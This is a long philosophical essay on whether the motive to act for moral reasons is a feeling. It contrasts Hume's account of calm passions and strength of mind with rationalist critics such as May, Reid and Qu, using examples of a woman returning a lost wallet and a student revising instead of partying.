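# Is concern for reasons itself a feeling? Hume's calm passions and Kant's respect for the moral law

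## What does it mean to ask whether concern for reasons is a feeling?

Much of the debate about moral motivation, or why people do what they think they ought to do, still goes back to two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Both had to account for the fact that people sometimes act simply because they see good reason to, and notice no emotion when they do. Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone, and that the quiet motives people credit to reason are passions so calm that people don't notice them. Kant held that reason can determine the will, and that the moral motive in human beings is respect for the moral law, a feeling that reason itself produces.

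A woman finds a wallet on a train seat, with some cash and a card giving the owner's name and address. Nobody saw her pick it up, and she could use the money. The owner seems well off, and she feels no pity for him. She thinks returning it is the right thing to do, so she walks to the address and hands it over. If a friend asked her that evening what she had felt, she would say "nothing in particular". What moved her?

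Joshua May's *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (2013) gives the example of someone who comes to want to return a wallet because they believe that doing so is best. Hume discusses a similar case in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He imagines that someone has lent him money and now wants it back, and he asks what motive he has to repay it. He rejects self-interest because, left to itself, it is a source of injustice. He rejects concern for the public because the loan might be secret, and because people don't usually think about the public interest when they pay their debts. He also rejects kindness to the lender, who might be an enemy, or a miser with no use for the money. That leaves a regard for honesty itself, which Hume grants is a good enough answer for civilised people. He also grants that someone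 who finds a virtuous motive missing in himself "may hate himself upon that account" and do the act from duty.

Hume's reservation is about where such a motive comes from. He holds that an act is virtuous only because of its motive. The thought "this is virtuous" therefore can't be the original motive that makes the act virtuous, because the explanation would be circular. He concludes that regard for honesty comes from education and human conventions. The mere existence of people like the finder is therefore no objection to Hume, since he knew about them and thought their motive needed explaining.

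May (2019), in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, discusses experiments by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson that might raise doubt about whether people care about doing right as such. Participants could flip a coin to decide who would get a reward. Many flipped it and then fudged the result, so that the coin "favoured" them about 90% of the time. The fudgers rated their conduct as moral, while the people who never flipped did not. Batson interprets this as hypocrisy, a selfish wish to look good in one's own eyes. May replies that wanting to be moral in one's own eyes is itself a concern to be moral, even if it holds up badly under temptation. May has a point, since people who cared only about the reward would have had no reason to flip the coin. But both interpretations leave open whether people feel this concern.

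### Judging and being moved

The finder judged that she ought to return the wallet, and something moved her to return it. Either might occur without the other. Another passenger might make the same judgement and keep the cash without feeling any guilt. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements but is wholly indifferent to them an amoralist, and they disagree about whether such a person could exist. A third passenger might return the wallet in hope of a reward, with no view about right and wrong.

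Moral judgment and motivation usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who thinks she ought to keep a promise rather than help a stranger. She ordinarily feels some pull to keep it, and if she changes her mind, the pull shifts to helping. Other beliefs don't motivate people in this way. A person can believe that an antibiotic cures an infection without being inclined to do anything about it.

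Sentimentalism about moral judgement is the view that judgements of right and wrong depend on feelings or other sentiments, while rationalism is the view that reason is enough to reach them. Antti Kauppinen's *What Is Sentimentalism?* distinguishes several kinds of dependence. Some sentimentalists claim that sentiments explain why people judge as they do, while others claim that a moral judgement consists in a sentiment or refers to one. Other versions concern what makes moral judgements true and how people come to know them. A sentimentalist need not think that the finder felt anything on the train. Adam Smith thought that most moral judgements follow general rules, but that the first perceptions of right and wrong required feeling. On a view like his, the finder can calmly apply a rule against keeping other people's things. Her judgement still depends on earlier feelings, which may have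 been other people's if she learned the rule from them.

May's *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) defends rationalism about both judgement and motivation, arguing that reasoning or inference fundamentally drives each. Much of this reasoning is unconscious, as when someone watching a film infers from two unhappy faces in separate rooms that a couple has quarrelled. Kauppinen objects that sentimentalists accept plenty of reasoning about the facts. Nobody denies that the finder used reason to work out whose wallet it was. The dispute is over the step from "this is his" to "I ought to give it back", and Kauppinen thinks May has not shown that people make this step by reasoning.

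Sentimentalism about moral motivation is the view that nobody acts on a moral judgement without some feeling or other sentiment to move them. Rationalists about motivation think that reason is enough. In recent philosophy this argument has largely been about desires, and May gives a compact statement of the two sides. A desire is *ultimate* if a person has it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. It is *motivated* if it rests on something that the person saw in its favour. Wanting a painkiller because you think it will cure your headache is a motivated desire but not an ultimate one. A sudden yen to touch someone's elbow is unmotivated. With these terms the positions are:

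- Motivational Humeanism: all ultimate desires are unmotivated.
- Motivational rationalism: some ultimate desires are motivated.

A Humean would explain the finder's action by a desire she already had, perhaps to do whatever is right, together with her belief that returning the wallet is right. A rationalist can say that the belief gave her a new desire to return the wallet, which served no earlier desire. Both can agree that she wanted to return it by the time she set off. For May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, the open question is whether the desire must always come before the normative belief. Like many philosophers, he uses "desire" for any essentially motivational state, so someone can be a Humean in his sense and think that the finder felt nothing.

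Hume connected the two topics in an argument. Moral convictions influence what people do, but reason alone is, in his phrase, "wholly inactive", so moral convictions do not come from reason alone. Hume thus draws a conclusion about judgement from a premise about motivation, and anyone who rejects the premise needs other grounds for the conclusion. Earlier sentimentalists had combined the two topics differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Francis Hutcheson traced moral approval to an inborn moral sense, but he thought this sense approves of benevolence as a motive, not the thought that an act is obligatory. Before him, the Earl of Shaftesbury had required a virtuous person to act for the very reason that something is worthy. The finder does well by Shaftesbury's standard but less well by Hutcheson's, unless she also had some wish for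 other people's happiness.

### Three things "it is a feeling" can mean

*Two Arguments for Sentimentalism* (2005) begins by complaining that most sentimentalists say very little about what a sentiment is, and that many seem ready to count almost any pleasant or unpleasant state of mind directed at an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deliberately uses the term even more broadly, to include emotions, desires, plans and dispositions to have them. The same person's concern can therefore count as a feeling in one sense of the word but not in another.

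It can mean that she had a *felt episode*, meaning that there was something it was like for her to care about returning the wallet as she looked at the card, just as there is something it is like to have a pang of guilt. By her own account she had no such episode, but that doesn't settle the question, because people can overlook a faint feeling. Hume's calm passions raise this difficulty because they move the will without any noticeable emotion.

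It can also mean that she had a *disposition* to such episodes. She felt nothing because nothing went wrong, but she would have felt guilty if she had kept the wallet, and dismayed if she had dropped it down a drain on the way. In this sense her concern probably was a feeling, much as a man loves his children while he is asleep. The disposition shows when people fail to act on their concern. May describes someone who keeps a lost $20 after thinking that he probably needs it more than the owner does, or that it must belong to some sleazy banker. Later, when he is calmer, the excuse no longer convinces him and he feels guilty.

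The guilt the finder would have felt if she had kept the wallet may be a sign of what she cares about, or it may be what she was trying to avoid. If she returned the wallet to avoid feeling guilty, she acted from self-interest, which is a different case.

Or the claim can mean only that she was in a *motivational state*, one that set a goal and moved her towards it, whether or not she felt anything. If the street is closed and she takes another, or nobody answers the door and she comes back the next day, that is good evidence that she had the goal. It would be equally good evidence about someone who never felt anything. In this sense the answer is yes almost by definition, since she returned the wallet on purpose, and May can agree without giving up any of his rationalism.

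People often talk past one another because they slide between these senses. Showing that the finder had a motivational state doesn't show that she felt anything. And even if she had no felt episode on the train, she might still have felt guilty had she kept the wallet. From here on, "feeling" means only a state that there is something it is like to be in, and dispositions and motivational states are referred to as such.

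### What a feeling would contribute

Suppose the finder did feel a slight tug when she saw the name on the card. We still would not know what the tug had to do with her returning the wallet.

The tug might *be* her concern. Caring that the wallet belongs to someone else would then be having that feeling, and without it his ownership would be just another fact about the wallet, like its colour. Or she might see by reason alone that she ought to return the wallet, but be moved to do so only through the feeling this recognition produces. Or recognising the reason might be enough to move her, with the tug only a side effect of that recognition.

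One way to tell these apart is to imagine the feeling gone and everything else left as it was.

| Role of the feeling | The finder without it |
| --- | --- |
| It is the concern | She knows whose wallet it is, and this doesn't matter to her |
| It is a step between recognising the reason and acting | She sees that she ought to return the wallet, and stays in her seat |
| It merely accompanies the act | She returns the wallet as before |

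Nobody can run this test cleanly on a real person. As May points out, the brain areas people associate with emotion belong to networks that also serve learning and inference, so damage to them rarely removes only feeling.

Knowing that a moral judgement came before a feeling does little to show whether the feeling helps produce the action. May argues that moral emotions are often consequences of moral beliefs. People who give up meat on moral grounds are more likely to become disgusted by it. People have little compassion for a student who missed classes to go away with friends, but readily sympathise with one who missed them because of a car accident. These findings are evidence that a judgement can come before a feeling. They don't show that the feeling has no effect on action, because the disgust might be what keeps the vegetarian from eating meat.

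Feelings can also come in earlier, by helping someone reach a judgement. May imagines watching a video about Syrian refugees, feeling intense compassion, and only then realising that his country ought to take them in. His compassion helps by directing his attention to suffering he had not fully taken in, which is a kind of help the finder did not need.

*What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen 2022) contrasts Hume, who holds that certain emotions are necessary elements of moral thought or virtue, with Kant, who holds that emotions distort moral judgement or at best result from it. The contrast is a fair first sketch, but Kant's respect fits it badly because respect is a feeling and Kant gives it a place in moral motivation itself. His readers disagree about whether respect is a step towards action or only accompanies it. For Hume, the finder's concern would itself be a calm passion,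 though it is unclear whether she has to feel it.

At least two further disputes depend on the answers to these questions. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that the moral thinking of autistic people supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's, given the common claim that autism involves a lack of empathy. Whether this counts against Hume depends on whether his account requires people to have pity for the owner of a wallet, a disposition to guilt, or just a motivational state. The other dispute is about purely rational beings with no feelings, if there are any. On Hume's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* presents it, such beings could not make moral evaluations. If concern for reasons has to be felt, one of them could never return a wallet because doing so was right, but perhaps it could if a motivational state is enough.

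## What did Hume mean by a calm passion?

Hume divides perceptions, meaning everything that can be present to the mind, into impressions and ideas. Impressions are livelier, and he thinks everyone already knows the distinction as the one between feeling and thinking. Someone who burns a hand has an impression, and has an idea when remembering the pain the next day. In *Division of the Subject*, the opening section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume sorts impressions by their causes. Original impressions, such as bodily pains, come from the body or the senses without any earlier perception. Secondary impressions come from original ones, or from ideas of them. The pain of gout is original, and the grief, hope and fear it causes are secondary. Passions are secondary impressions, and they include desire along with love, pride and fear.

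So the finder's desire to return the wallet counts as a feeling in Hume's division, but she may not notice it. Hume allows that impressions are sometimes so faint that people can't tell them from ideas, and he thinks that even love or grief may fade until it is almost imperceptible. He is interested in such quiet states because of an argument about what reason can do.

### Why reason cannot move anyone

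Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, attacks the old idea that virtue is the victory of reason over passion. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move the will, and that it can never oppose a passion. By "reason" he means the capacity to discover truth and falsehood. The argument that it can't move the will goes like this:

1. All reasoning is either demonstration, which compares ideas, as in mathematics, or probable reasoning, which works out causes and effects from experience.
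2. Demonstration moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will settle it. Arithmetic is useful to him only because he already has that purpose.
3. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel desire or aversion. Probable reasoning then shows them what would bring the thing about or prevent it, and the desire or aversion spreads to those causes.
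4. If they were indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other would not move them.
5. So reason directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else.

Much of this fits the wallet case well. The finder used probable reasoning to get from the card to the owner's door. If she had not cared whether he got his wallet back, his address would have interested her no more than any other.

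The weak point is the first step. Someone who thinks that reason can discover what people ought to do will say that Hume's list is incomplete, because "I ought to return this" is neither a theorem nor a claim about causes. Hume can't reply with his argument that moral convictions don't come from reason, because that argument assumes that reason is inactive.

The third step also helps the rationalist more than it seems to. Garrett, in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that Hume traces most desires to an "original instinct" to pursue pleasure and avoid pain. This instinct is a causal principle in the mind, not itself a desire, by which the thought of something pleasant produces a desire for it. On this reading, a belief can produce a new desire without an earlier desire, as long as the instinct is in place. A rationalist can then ask why a belief about duty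 couldn't produce a desire in the same way. Hume would reply that the desire still depends on the instinct, which reason can't replace, but his position here is closer to the rationalist's than his slogans make it sound.

### Why reason cannot oppose a passion

Hume thinks only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could push against a passion, the same push would move a person when the passion was absent, and he has just argued that reason alone never moves anyone. So when people speak of reason fighting passion, they must be misdescribing something else. Here he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is odd in an argument about what reason can do. G. J. Mattey, in his notes on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, suggests that Hume may mean only that people ought to regard reason as a slave, since its only function is inference.

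Mattey also gives as background John Locke's view that present uneasiness generally determines the will, but that people can suspend an action when they realise by reasoning that it would lead to worse uneasiness. Hume denies that reason can keep the mind in suspense even for a moment. He does accept that passions depend on beliefs. If he longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious, and you convince him that it won't, his longing stops. But he doesn't think reason has defeated the longing, because there was no opposing impulse.

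Hume also argues that a passion can't contradict the truth, because only something that represents the world can do that, and a passion represents nothing. He calls it an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of some other fact. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in only two cases, when someone fears or hopes for a thing that doesn't exist and when someone chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thinks, only the judgement is unreasonable. Without such a mistake, he notoriously concludes, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

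The comparison with height is hard to accept, because people are angry *at* someone and *about* something. Garrett softens it. On his reading, passions do have objects, but only through an idea that accompanies the impression. The finder's desire would then be an impression joined to the idea of the wallet back in its owner's hands, and only the idea would represent anything. Mattey raises a deeper difficulty. Hume's ideas are copies of impressions, and impressions of sense are original existences just as much as passions are. Either it is a mystery how ideas represent objects in the world, or some original existences do represent things. If some do, Hume needs a further reason for saying that passions don't.

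Even if the argument works, it proves less than Hume needs. It shows that a passion cannot contradict reason, but not that reason cannot produce a passion. A headache, for example, is neither true nor false, but reading can cause one. Kant later claimed that respect for the moral law is a feeling produced by reason. To rule out such a feeling, Hume has to rely on his earlier argument about demonstration and probability.

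### The desires people mistake for reason

Nearly everyone believes they have sometimes overcome a passion by reason, and Hume has to explain what happened instead. He says people sort their mental acts by how those acts feel. Reasoning usually involves no emotion, except in the most sublime or most frivolous philosophy, and some desires are just as calm. Since people can't feel any difference between such a desire and reasoning, they assume both come from the same faculty.

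These desires are the calm passions. Hume says that they produce "little emotion", and that people know them more from what they bring about than from how they feel. He puts them in two groups:

- **Instincts:** benevolence, resentment, love of life, and kindness to children.
- **The general appetite for good:** a desire for good and an aversion to evil "consider'd merely as such".

Hume counts resentment as a calm passion, so a calm passion need not be a good one. A person can nurse a quiet grudge for years. The general appetite for good is also less lofty than it sounds, because by good and evil Hume means pleasure and pain, or whatever brings them. Garrett explains that this appetite is calm because people think of its object only in the abstract. Someone who pays into a pension every month, without picturing any particular meal or holiday, probably acts from a desire of this sort. The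 appetite is close to ordinary prudence, and it would give the finder a motive to return the wallet only if she expected more pleasure from returning it than from keeping it.

The phrase "little emotion" is easy to misread because, as Garrett points out, Hume sometimes uses "emotion" for an agitation of the mind and sometimes for any mental feeling. A calm passion is an emotion in the wide sense that comes with little emotion in the narrow sense. On this reading it still feels like something. Without the agitation, people are less conscious of the feeling and remember it less well, but they can infer it from what they did. The finder's report that evening that she had felt "nothing in particular" is therefore consistent with Hume's theory, though a critic may say that it should count against the theory, and that Hume has made his theory too easy to defend.

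### Calm does not mean weak

In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume distinguishes how much agitation a passion causes from how much it influences the will. "Calm" and "violent" describe the agitation, while "weak" and "strong" describe the influence, so a calm passion can be strong and a violent one weak.

| | Weak | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | A slight preference for the window seat | A lifelong habit of paying debts on time |
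| Violent | A flash of anger at a slammed door, gone in a second | Terror that sends someone running from a burning house |

Hume says that once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", it usually causes no felt agitation, because everything else in the mind has already given way to it. A very strong motive may therefore be nearly impossible to feel. But he doesn't think calm passions generally win. He says that if you want to push a man into doing something, you will usually do better to work on his violent passions. The finder's calm tells us little about how strong her motive was. We would learn more from what she does with a wallet when her rent is overdue.

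The same passion can also become calmer or more violent, depending partly on distance. A good that excites a violent passion when it is near excites only a calm one when it is far off. In the *Dissertation on the Passions*, a later and shorter work, Hume observes that people say they avoid a distant evil "from reason", while the same evil close by fills them with horror. Someone can calmly book a dental appointment for March and be terrified in the waiting room. Hume explains in *Of contiguity and distance in space and time* that this happens because the mind conceives nearby things more forcefully than remote ones.

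Custom can also make a passion calm. In *Of the effects of custom*, Hume says the mind is stiff when it tries something new. The difficulty stirs up the "spirits", the supposed carriers of activity in the brain and nerves, which makes new things more pleasant or more painful than they would otherwise be. With repetition, the stir gives way to ease, and then to an inclination to do the thing again. Hume borrows the rule that custom strengthens active habits and weakens passive ones from "a late eminent philosopher", whom Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, identifies as Bishop Butler. For example, a nurse who has dressed hundreds of wounds no longer flinches at them and gets to work on the next one faster.

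Distance tends to weaken a passion as well as calm it, because the idea of a remote object is fainter. Custom can calm a passion while making it stronger, so it better explains the finder's calm. The first time she handed in something valuable, as a child, she may have felt a struggle and then pride. Thirty years later, returning things is a habit, and she does it without feeling either.

Hume thinks that conflict between two passions brings the agitation back, and that the stronger passion absorbs it and becomes more violent. He says the notion of duty is "seldom able to overcome" the passions opposed to it, and when it fails it tends to inflame them, which is how he explains the attraction of forbidden things. His view is consistent with the behavior of the people in Batson's experiments who flipped the coin and then fudged the result.

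### Strength of mind

When calm passions prevail over violent ones, Hume calls it strength of mind, a virtue he thinks nobody has all the time. He thinks earlier philosophers were wrong to suppose that only one kind of motive directs the will. The prospect of the greatest good doesn't always move people, since they often knowingly act against their own interest. Nor does present uneasiness, since they also resist violent passions for the sake of long-term plans. Which kind of passion prevails depends on a person's character and their state at the time. In *The same subject continu'd*, Hume adds that calm passions can control even the most furious violent ones when supported by reflection and resolution. This needn't contradict his claim that reason alone never motivates, because reflection might help by keeping a distant good clearly in view, which strengthens the desire for it.

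Some scholars have looked to the calm passions for a Humean account of which goals are rational in themselves. *Hume on Rational Final Ends* (Piper 1988) argues that Hume has no such account, and that he meant it when he said that preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger is not contrary to reason. Piper mentions John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Suppose that this man's desire is calm, and that it defeats every burst of boredom or hunger for company. He then has strength of mind by Hume's definition. Hume could find his life pointless, but he couldn't call its goal contrary to reason. Piper argues that this view of rationality is counterintuitive and refutes itself, and that interpreters can't spare Hume these objections by denying that he held it. She seems right about the texts, since Hume defines strength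 of mind by which passions win and doesn't discuss there whether their goals deserve to be pursued.

### What Hume took from Hutcheson

Before Hume, the moral-sense philosopher Francis Hutcheson had already separated calm "affections" from "passions" in his *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections*. On Inoue's (2013) account in *The causes of the calm and the violent passions in Hume's Treatise*, an affection inclines a person towards whatever they take to be a means to good, while a passion adds a "confused Sensation" that fixes the mind on the matter in hand and can prevent deliberate reasoning. Hutcheson also taught that people gain command over particular passions by frequently reflecting on a general desire, which strengthens it until it becomes habitual. Hume's account of strength of mind follows this closely, including the roles of reflection and habit.

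But Hume changed what he borrowed. Inoue cites John Wright's observation that Hume lets the same passion be calm at one time and violent at another, a possibility Hutcheson hardly discusses. She also cites James Moore's point that Hutcheson thought reason couldn't make people act virtuously because virtuous conduct needs virtuous motives, while Hume thought that reason, strictly speaking, doesn't prompt anyone to do anything. And while Hutcheson's affections go with a broad and accurate view of what is good, Hume's calm passions need only cause little disturbance, which is why his list can include resentment.

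### What "calm" describes

Part of this inheritance survives as an ambiguity about whether "calm" describes a kind of passion or a particular instance of one. At the start of Book 2, Hume calls the sense of beauty calm, and calls love, hatred, grief, joy, pride and humility violent. He immediately adds that the division is "far from being exact", because poetry and music can send people into raptures. Here he classifies kinds of state by how calm or violent they usually are. But when he says that a nearby good turns a calm passion into a violent one, he is describing a passion on a particular occasion. According to Inoue, James Harris complains that Hume never makes clear which he means. She answers that Hume follows Hutcheson and classifies by kind when he discusses the supposed combat of reason and passion, then shifts to particular occasions when he explains what makes passions violent.

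The ambiguity matters for strength of mind. If conflict stirs passions up, how can a calm passion defeat a violent one and still be calm? Annette Baier, whom Inoue quotes, thinks the best way to save Hume is to read "calm passion" as a passion that is typically calm. This is plausible, but it means that a person can act from a calm passion without feeling calm. Someone who resists a furious temptation out of love for her children, for example, acts from a calm passion even if she is shaking.

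Garrett thinks Hume needs both distinctions. The classification by kind separates the passions proper from other secondary impressions, such as the pleasure people take in beauty or virtue. Within the passions, Hume can then call particular instances calm or violent. A calm desire is still a passion because desires are usually violent. On this reading, moral approval isn't a passion, because it belongs to a kind that is usually calm. Garrett disagrees with a long line of commentators who call every secondary impression a passion, among them Páll Árdal in *Passion and Value in Hume's Treatise* (1966) and Elizabeth Radcliffe in *Hume, Passion, and Action* (2018).

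Suppose the finder approves of returning lost property. Garrett attributes to Árdal and Radcliffe the view that moral approval is itself a calm passion. On that view, her approval looks like the right sort of state to move her. On Garrett's own classification, it can move her to act only by giving rise to a further state, such as a desire or a feeling of shame.

Garrett and Radcliffe also disagree about what makes a feeling the kind of feeling it is. Garrett thinks Hume distinguishes kinds of passion by how they feel. This fits Hume's claim in *Of the Passions* that the sensations of pride and humility are "their very being and essence", so that without the pleasure there is no pride. According to Garrett, Radcliffe thinks that what makes something a pleasure or a pain depends on its effects on motivation. If the same were true of desire, the finder's walk to the owner's house would be better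 evidence of what her concern was than any memory of how it felt.

### Acting from a sense of duty

Hume describes someone who hates himself for lacking a virtuous motive and acts from duty instead. His example is a man who feels no gratitude but still returns a favour. The man may hope to become grateful through practice, or he may want to hide his lack of gratitude from himself as far as he can. He can return the favour and think he has done his duty, helped by people's habit of judging by actions, which are only signs of good motives, and partly forgetting the motives themselves.

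It is doubtful whether this man is concerned with reasons. He has a good reason to return the favour, namely that someone helped him, but on Hume's description he is mostly thinking about a defect in himself. If he wants to hide the defect, convincing self-deception would work as well as returning the favour. If he wants to cure it, he at least wants to become someone who responds to the right considerations. Hume also says that a person may sometimes perform an action "merely out of regard to its moral obligation", which sounds like a concern with whether the act is required. He never claims that self-hatred is behind every such case.

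Hume's theory allows people to care about reasons, in the sense of considerations such as a debt being due or a wallet having an owner. He claims that this care is a passion, and that the faculty that discovers these considerations can't produce it.

Self-hatred is a poor explanation of what the finder did, because it is painful and she reported no pain. She did notice that she felt no pity for the owner, but she would have to blame herself for lacking the motive that makes people respect property, and Hume denies that this motive is kindness towards the owner. His *Dissertation* suggests instead that a man who "adheres to justice from reason" really acts from a calm regard for the public good, or for his character "with himself and others". The public good is an unlikely motive here, for the reasons Hume gave in the case of the loan. Nobody saw the finder pick up the wallet, so her character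 with others wasn't at stake, which leaves only her own view of her character. But if she cared only about that, a good excuse for keeping the money would have served her as well as returning it, and she wasn't looking for one.

A trained regard for honesty suits the case better. If custom had made this a settled motive for her and nothing much opposed it on the train, Hume would expect her to return the wallet without noticing any feeling. A rationalist could accept nearly all of this but say that her upbringing taught her to recognise what she owes to other people. Hume has to say that her upbringing gave her a passion, and his main evidence for the passion is that she returned the wallet.

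## Is Hume entitled to a passion that is hardly felt?

If an action is the only evidence for the passion behind it, Hume can find a passion behind any action. Hsueh Qu, in *Hume’s (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, illustrates the problem with a student who reluctantly skips a party to revise for a test. She feels a pull towards the party and none towards her books, and as far as she can tell, she is revising because she thinks she should. Hume would say that a calm passion keeps her at her desk and that she mistakes it for reason. He discusses a similar case in his *Dissertation on the Passions*, in a passage that Klein and Matson reprint in *David Hume on Reason as a Passion*. People say that a man is "diligent in his profession from reason", but Hume attributes his diligence to a calm desire for riches.

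The student who reluctantly misses the party to revise is a harder case for Hume than the finder of the wallet, because she notices a feeling and acts against it, while the finder noticed no feeling either way. Hume thinks that conflict makes the stronger passion more violent. If a passion for revising defeated her passion for the party, she should feel it more easily than usual. Hume could answer that revising is such a settled habit for her that the party barely disturbs it, but then her reluctance is hard to explain.

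Critics therefore suspect that the calm passion is ad hoc, meaning that Hume adds it only to save his theory from a counterexample. Positing something unseen isn't always ad hoc. Astronomers posited Neptune to explain oddities in Uranus's orbit, and later found it with a telescope. They also posited a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. What would count as finding the student's passion?

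Qu quotes two critics who think Hume has no good answer. Barry Stroud, in his 1977 book on Hume, writes that Hume "does not prove, or even make very plausible" that a feeling or passion must be present whenever someone acts. Rachel Cohon, in *Hume's Morality* (2008), finds the appeal to calm passions inadequate if Hume means it as an empirical claim. According to *Reason, Morality, and Hume’s “Active Principles”* (2008), a commentary on her book, she thinks Hume denies that reason alone motivates but allows that beliefs as well as passions motivate. On her reading, Hume may not need a hidden passion in every case, so the problem matters less for her than for most readers of Hume.

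### Reid's complaint

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of Hume's generation, had already accused Hume of misusing words by making "passion" too wide and "reason" too narrow. In *The Principles of Action*, one of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), Reid complains that Hume calls every principle of action, meaning anything that moves people to act, a "passion", and keeps the name "reason" for the power of working out means to ends. Under those definitions, reason does serve the passions, but this is no longer surprising. Reid's charge is different from the charge that Hume relabels reason as passion, which is how people sometimes summarise it.

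Reid thinks that in ordinary language a passion is an agitation of the mind. He describes a man who knows that someone has wronged him and coolly considers the wrong and how to get redress. Reid calls this resentment without passion. Hume would call it a calm passion, but he and Reid could agree about everything the man did.

Hume makes the opposite accusation. In a passage from his second *Enquiry* that Klein and Matson reprint, he says that people attribute the decisions of their calm passions to pure reason "by a natural abuse of terms". He supports this by asking, in brackets, what else could pronounce an object "eligible", or worth choosing. Reid would answer that reason could, so Hume assumes what he needs to show.

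Klein and Matson argue that Hume's later works largely abandon the contrast between reason and passion and treat reason as a calm passion. If they are right, Hume did relabel reason as a passion. But in the *Dissertation* he distinguishes reason "in a strict sense", which judges truth and falsehood, from what people popularly call reason. He says that only the second is a calm passion, and he still denies that the first can move anyone by itself.

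Hume and Reid disagree about more than words, though. Reid accepts that every principle of action, even a rational one, involves a desire for something, and that desires can be calm. He can therefore agree that the student wants to pass her test. But he also thinks an appetite can conflict with a cool principle, such as a distant interest or a thought about duty, which has authority over the appetite without pushing against it. People then need self-control to do what they judge best. On this view, the student feels only one pull because there is only one. Hume can't accept this, because he thinks only an impulse can hold back an impulse. Reid's description fits her experience better than Hume's does, but he still has to explain how self-control keeps her in her chair if it isn't another impulse.

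### Making the claim true by definition

Stroud suggests that Hume would do better to stop looking for a feeling. Wanting something might just be a state in which, when you come to believe that an action will get it for you, you are moved to take that action. The desire need not be a separate item in the mind that produces the action. On this account, the student counts as wanting to pass because she revised once she believed that revising would help her pass, whatever she reports about her feelings. Stroud offers this account as a departure from Hume.

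John Bricke, in *Mind and Morality* (1996), puts forward a similar view as a reconstruction of Hume's own. He borrows from Michael Smith the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". We revise our beliefs to match the world, but we try to change the world to match our desires. Someone who finds no milk in the fridge stops believing there is some, but still wants milk and goes to the shop. Bricke argues that if an evaluative thought plays the role of a desire in producing action, it must have a desire's direction of fit, and so it can't be a belief. The student's thought that she ought to revise would then be a desire, even if it seems to her exactly like a belief.

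These proposals change the kind of claim Hume is making. Hume distinguishes relations of ideas, which people can know just by thinking, from matters of fact, which they can learn only from experience. If a passion is by definition whatever sets the end of an action, then "passions set the ends of actions" is a relation of ideas. The claim then needs no evidence from experience, so the objection about missing evidence no longer applies.

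Qu thinks this cure is worse than the disease. He argues that anyone who makes Hume's thesis true by definition faces a dilemma, which depends on how much they put into the definition:

- **Nothing but the role.** If a passion is just whatever sets an end, the thesis is trivial. It is like saying that egg-breakers break eggs, where "egg-breaker" is a name for whatever breaks them. A rationalist could accept the definition and add that reason is therefore a passion.
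- **The role and something more.** Suppose that a passion must also have some further character, such as a certain feel. The thesis then rules out that anything without this character could set an end. Hume can't rule that out by definition, because he holds that, a priori, "any thing may produce any thing".

The trivial version would not help Hume refute people who believed that reason can move the will. He also mocked ancient philosophers for "explaining" puzzling events by attributing them to a faculty or an occult quality. Saying that the student was in a state that makes people revise does not explain why she revised.

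The other half of the dilemma depends on Hume's view of causes. You can learn what one billiard ball will do to another only by watching, not by thinking about what a billiard ball is. In the same way, thinking about what a belief is can't show that no belief ever sets an end. Bricke tries to avoid the dilemma by saying that desires have a character of their own, as basic elements in a theory that explains human behaviour. Qu replies that their main part in that theory is to set ends, which leads back to triviality.

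The definitional readings also fit Hume's texts badly. In *Of the will and direct passions*, Hume counts desire as an impression, and so as a distinct item in the mind. Stroud says a desire need not be a distinct item.

Qu accepts identifying a thing by what it does, as long as someone then checks the identification against evidence. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives other particles their mass, but also as a vibration of a certain field. If it turned out that tiny fairies were weighing the particles down, physicists would say that they had been wrong about where mass comes from rather than conclude that Higgs bosons are fairies.

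A Humean could treat desires the same way, by describing them fully enough to recognise one and then looking at what set the student's end. But Qu thinks this doesn't help with the original objection. Both sides expect the state to have the same effects, so only how it feels could settle whether it is a desire or a belief, and he grants that it feels like a belief.

Hume and the rationalist could still disagree about what makes the student's motive to revise stronger or weaker. Hume thinks that distance weakens a passion, so he would expect her to work harder the night before the test than a month before, even if she was equally sure all along that she ought to revise. If she does, her judgement alone doesn't determine how strongly she is moved. A rationalist can reply that fear adds to her motive as the test gets closer, so the evidence isn't decisive, but it is better than asking her what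 she felt.

### Does the student feel anything?

Some commentators have taken calm passions to be completely unfelt. Qu cites Daniel Shaw, who in 1989 interpreted them as dispositions to have certain desires if the person thought about the relevant objects. This reading would be awkward for Hume, who claims to rely on experience and so is not entitled to posit mental states that nobody experiences.

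Like Garrett, Qu thinks that Hume's calm passions are felt, if only faintly, and he makes a good case for it. Hume says that they "cause no disorder in the soul", but neither does contentment, and people certainly feel that. He also says that people confuse calm passions with the conclusions of reason because "their sensations are not evidently different". For Hume a belief is a lively idea, and people can feel its liveliness. If calm passions resemble beliefs in how they feel, they must feel like something. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume says that we never need to suppose that a passion existed and operated while nobody perceived it.

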